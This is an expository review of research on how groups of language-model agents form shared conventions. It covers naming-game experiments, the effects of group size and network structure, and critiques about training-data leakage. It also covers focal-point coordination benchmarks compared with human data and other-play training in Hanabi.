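Large Llama groups did not settle on one word for the pairs "less"/"more" and "old"/"young" but stayed in a mixed state, although small groups can still agree by chance. For "less"/"more", agreement on either word is unstable, so a group that comes close to it drifts away again. For "old"/"young", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is borderline, meaning that small deviations neither clearly grow nor clearly die out. The simulations stopped after 1,000 rounds, but the equations also lead to mixed states, so more rounds would probably not have produced agreement. In the other 42 combinations of model and word pair, all groups agreed except a few small QwQ groups choosing between "husband" and "wife".

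### When groups become too large to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found the opposite effect of group size, with many models agreeing in small groups but not in large ones. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others with the option each supported, "k" or "z", and said which it wanted to support. Agents were not paired, had no memory and received no reward for matching. Half of the group started with each option.

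If $m$ is the lead of one option, as a fraction of the group, the chance that an agent picks that option is roughly

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(Fm)\right]$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and $F$, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support "k", so $m$ is 0.2. An agent then has a 60 per cent chance of picking "k" if $F$ is 1, and a 77 per cent chance if $F$ is 3.

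A majority can grow only if $F$ is above 1. When the lead $m$ is small, $\tanh(Fm)$ is close to $Fm$, so the average lead among the agents that choose next is about $Fm$. This is larger than $m$ if $F$ is above 1 and smaller than $m$ if $F$ is below 1.

Unanimity takes more. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a chance of about $e^{-2F}$. A group of $N$ agents will therefore have about $Ne^{-2F}$ dissenters at any time, and this number is below one only if

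$$F > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The required $F$ is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000, but for most models, $F$ fell as the group grew. It dropped below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the last figure is rough because the researchers timed only one run at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

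A group that is not unanimous can still be close to it. With an $F$ of 2, a group of 1,000 agents would practically never be unanimous, but about 98 per cent of them would support the same option at any moment, and about 96 per cent of random pairs would match. For some models, however, $F$ fell below 1 in larger groups, so no lasting majority could form.

Differences in design explain why size helped in one study and hurt in the other. Flint and colleagues point out that De Marzo's agents see the whole population. Their list gets longer as the group grows, and the models respond differently to long lists. De Marzo and colleagues found no similar decline when they asked the models simply to count, so the problem is probably not just arithmetic. In the naming game, an agent sees its last five meetings whatever the group's size, so size does not change how it chooses. De Marzo and colleagues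 also swapped the names of the two options at random to cancel out any preference for one of them. In the naming game, such preferences drive large groups towards the same word every time.

The limits on group size therefore apply most directly to agents that consult a list of everyone's choices, such as a public register of which protocol each agent supports. They don't show that agents that interact in pairs would fail to agree.

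De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, later used a similar design with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, but left the models' preferences in place. Groups of 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the second, nearly all groups ended up with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from any starting point. A large enough majority can thus keep a group on an option it would not otherwise choose, but only if the preference against that option is not too strong. This also limits the predictions of Flint and colleagues, because their agents always started with empty memories, while agents that a company puts to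 work may already have a history.

### Did the models already know the game?

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of coordination games, which may partly explain why the models agree. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules from the first experiment and asked whether the set-up reminded them of anything. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be reproducing published results instead of forming a convention of their own. They also object that the program deleted an agent's other words after a match, which makes further matches on the same word trivially more likely.

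Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the deletion as a standard part of the naming game. They add that it doesn't make agreement across the group trivial, because different pairs first match on different letters. When they asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player. An agent that followed the textbook advice for playing against one player would stick to its first successful letter forever, and the group would stay divided. They also note that a committed minority can change the group's convention, which would be odd if the agents were following a script.

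The later study by Flint and colleagues answers the objection about deletion better, because its agents remember their last five meetings, including the mismatches, and the groups still agree.

The objection about prior knowledge is harder to dismiss. Agents may well repeat what worked and copy a partner after a mismatch because of their training. But training would not give them a reason to choose one of two equivalent letters over the other, or lead them to expect the reversals. Whether a habit comes from texts about game theory also matters little for predicting how deployed agents will behave, since they were trained on the same texts. The experiments do not show whether agents have the same habits in a task that does not look like a coordination game.

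In De Marzo's experiments, groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs without any reward, so the reward for matching doesn't fully explain convergence either. But none of these experiments tested agents that gain more from one option than from the other, as a company's agent might if the company owned one of two competing protocols.

### Other models, mixed groups and richer tasks

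All the models in the two naming-game studies came out before mid-2025. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the game with twelve models that anyone can download, again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Eight models formed a convention in every run, and two did so in 90 per cent of runs. The remaining two, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, never formed one within the limit of 3,000 meetings (125 rounds).

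Bin Tareaf first gave every agent the names in the same order, and the program replaced any answer it couldn't read with the first name on the list. Both choices could have made agreement too easy. In another test, each agent got the names in its own order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of the eight models in this test still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. Even with shuffled lists, the models that agreed were faster than a classical simulation of the game. Bin Tareaf attributes their speed to preferences that all copies of a model share.

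Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 agents agreed in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona, but in none when a table replaced it. Llama3.1-8B agents went from never agreeing to always agreeing when they were given a self-interested persona. A failure to agree in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model's agents can't agree in other set-ups.

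Bin Tareaf's models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so these results may not hold for the strongest current models. Those might agree more readily, since the more capable models in De Marzo's first study followed the majority more strongly. But that study compared only ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

Copies of one model have the same preferences and respond to a given history in the same way, which should make agreement easier. Agents from different companies may lack this advantage. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games mixing models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. The paper's explanation is that language models tend to pick the option most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. If this holds outside the game, differences between models would not prevent a shared convention,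 but the owners of the strongest models would have more influence over what it is.

Most of these groups were also well mixed, unlike the networks in the experiments by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert and in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

Picking one of two words is a very simple task. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices that their partners could consider. Groups still developed preferences that their members did not have, and these preferences were still stronger in larger groups. The researchers have not yet tested whether reversals still occur when agents give reasons.

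*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies a richer task, but its agents are neural networks trained from scratch to describe pictures to each other, not language models. After about 100,000 interactions per agent, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents had reached similar levels of success and conventionality (the extent to which agents use a common language).

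In another test, with pictures of faces, agents that did not imitate each other communicated successfully 98.6 per cent of the time, but their conventionality was only 68.4 per cent. Moderate imitation raised conventionality to 82.7 per cent and lowered success slightly, to 97.4 per cent. In the letter game, two agents succeed only if they pick the same letter, whereas agents that can learn to understand each other's words have less need to use the same ones and can communicate successfully without settling on one convention.

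## What splits a population into several conventions?

In most experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Deployed agents mix less freely. A company's purchasing agent may deal all day with the same stock and accounting agents, and only occasionally with a supplier's agent. If enough of a group's interactions are between its own members, the group can keep its own convention indefinitely, no matter how many outside agents use a different one.

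### How a small group holds out

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, works out how much is enough. Each agent in the model has fixed contacts and uses the same convention with all of them. Suppose a match on convention A earns an agent a, a match on convention B earns b, and a mismatch earns nothing. If a share s of an agent's contacts use A, then A earns it as per meeting on average, and B earns b(1 − s). A is at least as good as B if

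$$s \ge q, \quad \text{where } q = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's contacts are also in the group. Suppose an agent does better with convention A when more than a share q of its contacts use A, and better with B when less than that share do. A split is then stable if the A users form a q-cohesive group and the B users form a (1 − q)-cohesive group, because no agent can gain by switching.

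When two date formats are equally good, q is one half. An agent with three contacts then needs two of them in its own group, since one would be less than half. Three agents that all deal with one another meet this condition: each has two contacts inside the trio and one outside. If the trio puts the day first and everyone else puts the month first, each member of the trio matches in two thirds of its dealings. By switching alone, it would match in only one third. The trio's format is safe whether there are 13 other agents or 13 million. (The others keep theirs too, as long as none of them has two contacts in the trio.)

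Even a better format may fail to spread into a group that uses another one. If a match on day-first dates is worth 1 and a match on month-first dates is worth b, a member of the trio that switches loses two matches worth 1 each and gains one worth b, so it benefits only if b is above 2. Hierarchies can protect a local convention even more. Suppose every agent directs nine others and reports to one. In any branch, only the agent at the top has a contact outside the branch, and that is one of its ten contacts. A rival convention would have to be worth more than nine times as much to spread into the branch from above.

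A smaller group has no such protection in a well-mixed population, because its members always have more contacts outside the group than inside it. The same is true of members of two equal-sized groups, since an agent is not its own contact.

Each agent in Morris's model must use the same convention with all its contacts. Software agents can often use different conventions with different contacts, like the warehouse agent that learned the other group's name for the crate. The condition also covers only whether an existing split can last. Experiments are needed to find out whether groups split in the first place.

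### People on rings and random networks

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran the naming game with people recruited online. In each trial, 24 people tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, and could type any name. In every round, each person played with one contact, earned 50 cents for a match or lost 25 cents for a mismatch, and saw only what that contact had written. Nobody knew how many others were playing.

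Some groups played on a ring, where each person's contacts were the two nearest people on each side. Their success rate rose quickly, reaching 50 per cent as early as round 4 in some trials, and then stalled. After 25 rounds it was no higher than 75 per cent, and no name ever reached more than 45 per cent of the players. Groups on random networks where everyone had four contacts did no better. On both kinds of network, an average of one third of the players used the most popular name.

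Groups that mixed freely did worse at first, because people seldom met the same partner again and could not form a local habit. But by round 12 over 60 per cent of the players used the same name, and by round 22 everyone did. Groups of 48 gave similar results on all three networks, and a single freely mixing group of 96 also agreed on one name.

The ring might not have stayed divided over more rounds. The last person in a stretch of people who use the same name has two contacts inside the stretch and two outside, so neither name is better for that person and the border can move either way by chance. In simulations of the naming game on such networks, some stretches slowly expand and replace others until one name is left. Twenty-five rounds are enough to show that local contact delays agreement, but not that it prevents it.

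In *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between rings and free mixing over 40 rounds, as part of a study with 1,040 people. Shared names again emerged much faster with free mixing.

Other groups in that study read about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster and tried to match each other's hashtags for it. Free mixing helped them less. People kept trying new hashtags for longer, probably because a hashtag has to fit the story, whereas any name will do for a face. The most successful name, Emily, matched in 65 per cent of the meetings in which someone used it, compared with about 40 per cent for the most successful hashtag, #Nuclear. So a group can be slow to agree even when everyone meets everyone, if its members have their own ideas about which option fits best.

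### Sixteen agents and three memory lengths

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each of their sixteen language-model agents three contacts, so the two-out-of-three condition applies directly. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters, and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model showed no significant preference among the letters. The researchers ran each combination of eight networks and three memory lengths 18 times, for 432 runs in total. Each run lasted 1,600 meetings, or 200 per agent.

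Four of the networks had tight clusters, long paths between agents, or both. (The paper calls them "centralized", although every agent has the same number of contacts.) More letters survived on these networks than on the other four, and longer memory left more letters on both kinds. Speed was less simple:

| Memory | Network | Success rate at the end | Meetings until the run settled |
|---|---|---|---|
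| 2 | clustered | 0.942 | 926 |
| 2 | other | 0.996 | 419 |
| 10 | clustered | 0.891 | 190 |
| 10 | other | 0.852 | 615 |

With a memory of 5, the success rates were 0.906 on clustered networks and 0.915 on the others. A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use never again rises more than half a letter above that run's final average, so a run can settle on several letters. With a memory of 10, clustered networks settled after about 24 meetings per agent and then typically kept several letters for the remaining 176.

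Longer memory made the clustered networks settle about five times faster and the others about one and a half times slower. It can speed up settling by making agents less likely to adopt a letter from outside their cluster. Suppose an agent has two contacts in its own cluster, both using C, and one outside, using M, and it picks the most common letter in its memory, tossing a coin if there is a tie. It picks M a third of the time with a memory of 2, 21 per cent of the time with a memory of 5, and 14 per cent with a memory of 10. Agents with short memories keep bringing the outside letter into their cluster, so borders between clusters stay unsettled longer and one letter has more chances to take over the neighbouring cluster. If agents have long memories, they soon ignore the outside letter and the border stops shifting.

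On the other networks, most of an agent's contacts rarely interact with one another, so early on they use different letters and no letter dominates the agent's memory. A long memory then mostly holds letters that the agent's partners have stopped using, so an agent that remembers only two meetings switches to its partners' current letters sooner.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert offer a similar explanation, and the results for individual agents support it. They measured how much each agent acts as a bridge by counting the shortest paths between other agents that run through it. In all eight networks, bridges had lower success rates than other agents, and the penalty was about 40 per cent steeper with a memory of 5 or 10 than with a memory of 2. A bridge between groups that use different letters cannot match both. If two of its three contacts use C and the other uses M, it will fail in at least a third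 of its meetings, while agents deep inside either group never fail. Agents whose contacts also dealt with one another did better than average, and longer memory increased their advantage.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert advise developers who want a common standard to give agents short memories and use networks that mix them widely. That advice is based on one model and very small groups, and short memory has a drawback outside the game, where agents need their history for other things. Changing which agents interact is probably more practical than shortening their memories.

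### Larger networks

Networks of thousands of agents mostly slowed agreement without preventing it. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for four models and eleven word pairs. They compared free mixing with three random networks: one in which every agent had exactly four contacts, one in which most agents had four or five, and one with hubs, which are agents with many more contacts than most.

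Apart from Llama's two mixed-state pairs, all 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run on every network. GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 agents generally took longer to agree when they had fewer contacts. With four contacts each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as with free mixing, depending on the word pair. With 16 contacts, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of extra contacts removed most of the delay. Llama showed no consistent pattern, and for three word pairs, agents with fewer contacts agreed faster.

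In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could interact with any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When every agent had four contacts, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. Chance would matter less in larger populations, so the reversals must come from the network.

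Llama's "young" and "old" are the odd case, because sparse networks rescued a pair that large well-mixed groups could not settle:

| Network | Average contacts per agent | Runs that agreed, 1,000 agents | Runs that agreed, 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| free mixing | everyone | 0% | 0% |
| with hubs | about 9 | 7% | 0% |
| mostly four or five contacts | about 5 | 100% | 100% |
| exactly four contacts | 4 | 100% | 100% |

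Small groups can also settle this pair with free mixing, but a group of 200 took 2,160 population rounds on average, compared with 51 when each member had four contacts.

To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every meeting, so that each agent kept its number of contacts but no longer had lasting partners. No run agreed on "young" or "old" any more. Having few contacts is therefore not enough, and the contacts also have to stay the same. An agent that remembers five meetings and has four lasting contacts must have met at least one of them twice within its memory. Two partners that have just matched soon meet again and can confirm their choice before others disturb it. These repeated meetings probably let patches of agreement survive long enough to grow, although the reshuffling shows only that lasting partners are necessary. In a large well-mixed population,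 the next partner is nearly always a stranger. A hub meets so many different agents that it may behave almost as if it were in such a population, which would explain why the network with hubs failed.

With the words "less" and "more", Llama agents reached agreement in only a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents and exactly four contacts each, and in no other runs. Keeping the same partners also usually hindered agreement. On the network with hubs, reshuffling the links made agreement 14 per cent faster in the typical case and 45 per cent faster in the ten slowest combinations.

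### Why networks divide agents in one study and unite them in another

Both studies put language-model agents on sparse networks, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found lasting splits while Passaro and colleagues found almost none. The length of the runs does not explain the difference. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's clustered networks of sixteen agents with long memories settled after about 12 population rounds and had another 88 in which to unite. In Passaro and colleagues' study, Llama's "young" and "old" needed a median of 64 to 79 rounds to unite when each agent had four contacts.

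Clustering is a more likely reason. In a random network of 10,000 agents with four contacts each, two contacts of the same agent almost never interact with each other, so trios like the one that keeps its date format are very rare. Agents' lasting partners also have partners in distant parts of the network, so habits spread beyond the local group.

The options also differed. With ten letters that the model was equally likely to choose, separate clusters could easily settle on different ones. Passaro's agents had two words, and groups of a given model usually favour one of them. All agents share this bias, so it pushes every neighbourhood towards the same word. The bias works like a higher payoff for that word in Morris's condition, because a group that starts with the other word needs more of its contacts to be within the group to keep using it.

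Neither study combined thousands of agents with tight clusters, the arrangement most like a market of companies where each company's agents deal mainly with one another. Morris's condition doesn't depend on population size, so it gives some reason to expect splits in that arrangement, at least between options that are about equally attractive.

### Agents built on different models

A bias toward one word helps a population converge only if its agents share that bias, and Phi groups settled on "her" while Llama groups settled on "his". If one company ran its agents on Phi and another on Llama, and the agents dealt mostly with others from their own company, the two companies would probably settle on different words even if chance played no part. The limited contact between the companies' agents would then help both words persist.

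Models also differ in how fast they form a convention. With shuffled lists of names, the fastest model that Bin Tareaf tested formed one about 28 times faster than a classical simulation of the naming game, which took 2,076 meetings. The slowest model that formed one was about twice as fast as the simulation. In a mixed population, fast agents could therefore establish a convention before slow ones have chosen anything.

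Once agents have some history, however, different models may respond to it similarly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 decisions from their runs and showed two other models the same histories. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 94.2 per cent. That fits the mixed-model naming games in *Who Is the Influencer?*, which still ended in shared conventions. Differences between models seem most likely to cause a split when agents start with empty memories and meet few agents that run on other models.

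Agents that can argue may behave differently from agents that only exchange letters. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI in pairs. Both models labelled a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choice. If they disagreed, one saw the other's label and explanation and labelled the text again. An influence score of 0 means that the second opinion never moved the model towards the other label, and 1 means that the model always adopted the other label.

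Most scores were above 0.5, so a single exchange often ended the disagreement. The model that received the message mattered more than the model that sent it. Google's Gemma 27B labelled 99.95 per cent of the sarcasm texts the same way every time when it worked alone, but scored 0.89 after seeing another opinion. Influence between two models could also be very uneven. On the same texts, the score was 0.58 when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b influenced Meta's Llama 70B, but 0.11 when Llama influenced gpt-oss. In a population that mixed the two, gpt-oss's choices would presumably spread.

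Some pairs drifted further apart. Alibaba's Qwen 72B rarely gave way to Llama on sarcasm (its score was 0.13) and often became more certain of its own label. When the researchers removed the explanations and showed only the labels, the score rose to 0.53. Explanations can therefore keep two models apart when labels alone would have brought them together. The effect depends on the pair, since Llama followed Qwen slightly less without the explanations.

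Larger models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones from the same family, which is some evidence against the idea that the strongest model sets the convention. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, because the models had to argue for their choices, not just choose consistently. The tasks also had correct labels, and the models gained nothing by matching, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about conventions.

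### Dialects and communities

Dialects appeared among artificial agents before language models were in wide use. In 2019, Laura Graesser, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained neural networks from scratch to communicate in simple games. When two communities came into contact, one's language could replace the other's or a new mixed language could form, depending on how many links there were within and between the communities. In a chain of communities, neighbours understood each other better than distant ones did.

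There is less evidence from language-model agents outside such games. Passaro and colleagues mention Emergence World, a continuously running simulation in which groups of dozens of agents have created and maintained shared institutions. This is evidence of convergence within a group, but separate groups could still end up with different institutions.

Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit on which only AI agents post, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. The site has many topical communities, but *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a single general community held 70.2 per cent of the posts in its data. If agents from the topical communities also spend much of their time there, those communities would have difficulty meeting Morris's condition.

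Even so, *MoltNet* (2026) found recurring patterns of posting in most communities, stable enough for a program to identify. Agents also objected when others broke the pattern. After posts in a format called mbc-20 spread through parts of the site, agents complained about them in 90 communities, 60 of which had not received many of these posts themselves. These complaints suggest that the agents treat the usual way of posting as something others ought to follow.

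A community can have its own way of writing without having a convention. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) argues that Moltbook's communities differ in language mainly because similar agents gather in the same places, and less because agents adapt to their neighbours. The agents have no lasting memory, and their behaviour depends mostly on their standing instructions and the current thread. Moving agents between communities would help separate the two explanations. An agent that follows a convention should adopt the new community's way of writing, while one that joined because it already wrote like the others should keep its own.

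## Can agents that have never met choose the same convention?

In the naming games, agents could learn from earlier meetings. When two companies' agents first meet, they have no such history to help them choose the same option from several equally good ones. People in the same position still often choose the same option.

### Schelling's focal points

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people have to meet in New York City but have not agreed on a time or place and cannot contact each other. Schelling put this problem to a group of students, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The terminal is a focal point, meaning that it stands out and each person can expect the other to notice this, even though it is no better a place to meet than thousands of others.

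Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes Schelling as saying that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". He did not think that such problems had a correct clue to be found.

Schelling's experiments were informal. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) reported controlled ones in *The Nature of Salience*. They asked one group to answer open questions however they liked, and asked another to try to give the same answer as a partner they could not see. Answers matched far more often in the second group, and the most common answer sometimes differed between the groups. When asked to name a number, the first group chose 7 most often and the second chose 1.

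### Two explanations

One explanation is that people guess what others will pick. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind, a level-1 player picks what they expect level-0 players to pick, a level-2 player picks what they expect level-1 players to pick, and so on. The other explanation, team reasoning, is that people ask what "we" should do. They look for a rule that would work well for both players if both followed it, such as "take the odd one out", even if it selects an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

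*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which these two ways of reasoning lead to different choices. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If a level-0 player pulls a lever at random, a level-1 player expects 0.1 from each of the nine and 0.09 from the tenth. Level-1 players therefore choose among the nine, and so do players at all higher levels. Two such players match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Team reasoners see that nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so both pull the tenth and get 0.9 every time.

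The switch from 7 to 1 looks like team reasoning, because 1 is the smallest positive number and a simple rule singles it out. But people may also have wrongly guessed that others would pick 1. In a 2010 study, Nicholas Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested this by giving three instructions for the same lists of options. "Pick" asked people to choose an option, "guess" asked them to predict another person's choice, and "coordinate" asked them to choose the same option as a partner. If people coordinate by guessing, their "guess" and "coordinate" answers should be similar.

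### The coordination index

To compare the results, one needs a measure of agreement. The coordination index is the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If $m_j$ of $n$ players chose option $j$, then

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Sunday night. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second person, and the two agree in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 of them, so the index is 36/90 = 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 2. Random choices would give about 1, and complete agreement would give 5.

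Bardsley and colleagues tested about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. In Amsterdam, the average normalised index was 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham, the averages were much closer, at 1.98 and 2.18. When coordinating, people in Amsterdam seem to have done something other than guess, while those in Nottingham may mostly have guessed. The researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the setting.

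### Language models on the same questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave these questions to more than 20 models. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table shows the normalised index for people, three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 72 billion. The last two columns show results with a prompt about local culture.

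| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
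| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models outscore people by the most in picking, where they aren't asked to agree. The comparison favors the models, because asking one model 90 times is more like asking one person 90 times than asking 90 people. The instruction to coordinate also raises the models' scores much less. In Nottingham, people's score rises by 0.98 between picking and coordinating, while Llama's rises by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. Most of the models' agreement seems to come from shared habits, and little of it from attempts to match.

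These habits differ between families of models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions. Models agreed more within a single family because their answers varied less. If all Llama models chose Friday and all Qwen models chose Saturday, each family would score 5 alone, but an equal mix would score about 2.5. Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat the single families on these tasks, but in their table people beat only Qwen, and only at coordinating.

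### Where models miss the focal point

The pooled models differed most from people on three Nottingham questions. In one, which asked for a time of the week, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

Another list contained Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, and the models tended to take whichever option came first. That rule works well only if everyone sees the options in the same order, and the order changed between runs. When a prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score for guessing rose to 4.75, compared with 2.77 for people.

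The third question was about prizes. People who were coordinating scored 4.33, mostly by choosing "win money". The models scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when just picking. The prompt about different options made the models agree more with one another, raising their score to 3.25, but their most common choice was now "win nothing", which people would hardly ever choose.

More reasoning did not help either, and it sometimes lowered the score when Aharon and colleagues varied how long the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then took the first option anyway. Reasoning can also turn up too many clues, and a clue is useful only if the partner thinks of the same one. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime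 number. With the culture prompt and a high reasoning setting, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

The culture prompt raised every score in the table. For the times of the week, scores came close to the maximum (4.74 for coordinating) because the models now nearly always chose Saturday night. The prompt did not help with Florida. The cause of the improvement is not entirely clear, because the culture prompt for coordinating changed the partner from another language model to a human and also placed that human in the same city. But the mention of a place must have had some effect of its own, because scores also rose for picking, which has no partner.

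Agreement among models is a poor guide to how well they match people. Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. When the task was to coordinate in Nottingham, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone if the model was given the plain prompt, and 0.49 lower if it was given the culture prompt. In Amsterdam, the culture prompt reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09.

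### When each side prefers a different outcome

Companies may want to make the same choice but disagree about which option is best. Aharon and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players, each with a square on a board, separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disk to the nearer player is a natural focal point. Two people earned about 51 points between them over ten boards. When the larger GPT-oss model took one person's place, the pair earned about 61, but with the smaller model it earned about 47. If both players had claimed every disk, they would have lost about 42.

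*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) examines independent copies of one model in games that they play only once, without communicating. In one example, both players earn something only if they match, but one prefers option A and the other prefers B. Both copies choose A, so one earns 3 and the other earns 2. Even the lower payoff is better than the 1.2 each would average in the equilibrium where both players randomise. The same tendency to choose alike would make coordination harder in games where the players have to take different roles.

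### Private conventions in Hanabi

Agents that learn by playing with one another, without human text, can develop habits that no outsider shares. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint about which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or rank.

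In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. In self-play, it controls all the players during training, and the players can then give hints a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This works very well between players that learned it together. But Hu and colleagues found a pair of agents in which one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

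The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods. They then compared each agent's score with its training partner and its average score in cross-play, where it plays with agents from separate training runs of the same method:

| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
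| self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task trains agents to recognize whether each of their cards is safe to play or discard, which encourages them to rely on what they know about the cards. The other addition, other-play, is the paper's main proposal.

### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues ask which training method independent designers should all use if their agents will have to work together. This is close to the team reasoner's question, with designers in place of players. Their answer is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Swapping blue and red throughout a game of Hanabi changes nothing about its rules, so training runs have no common reason to give blue a special meaning. Other-play therefore shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. It looks for the strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ with the highest average score

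$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected score of two strategies together and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. A private meaning for "blue" loses points under this training, because the partner sees blue as some other colour most of the time. In the lever game, the shuffling mixes up the nine equal levers but leaves the odd one in place, so other-play chooses the odd lever.

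Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the shuffled labels. One trained agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours does not remove. The method also helped when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

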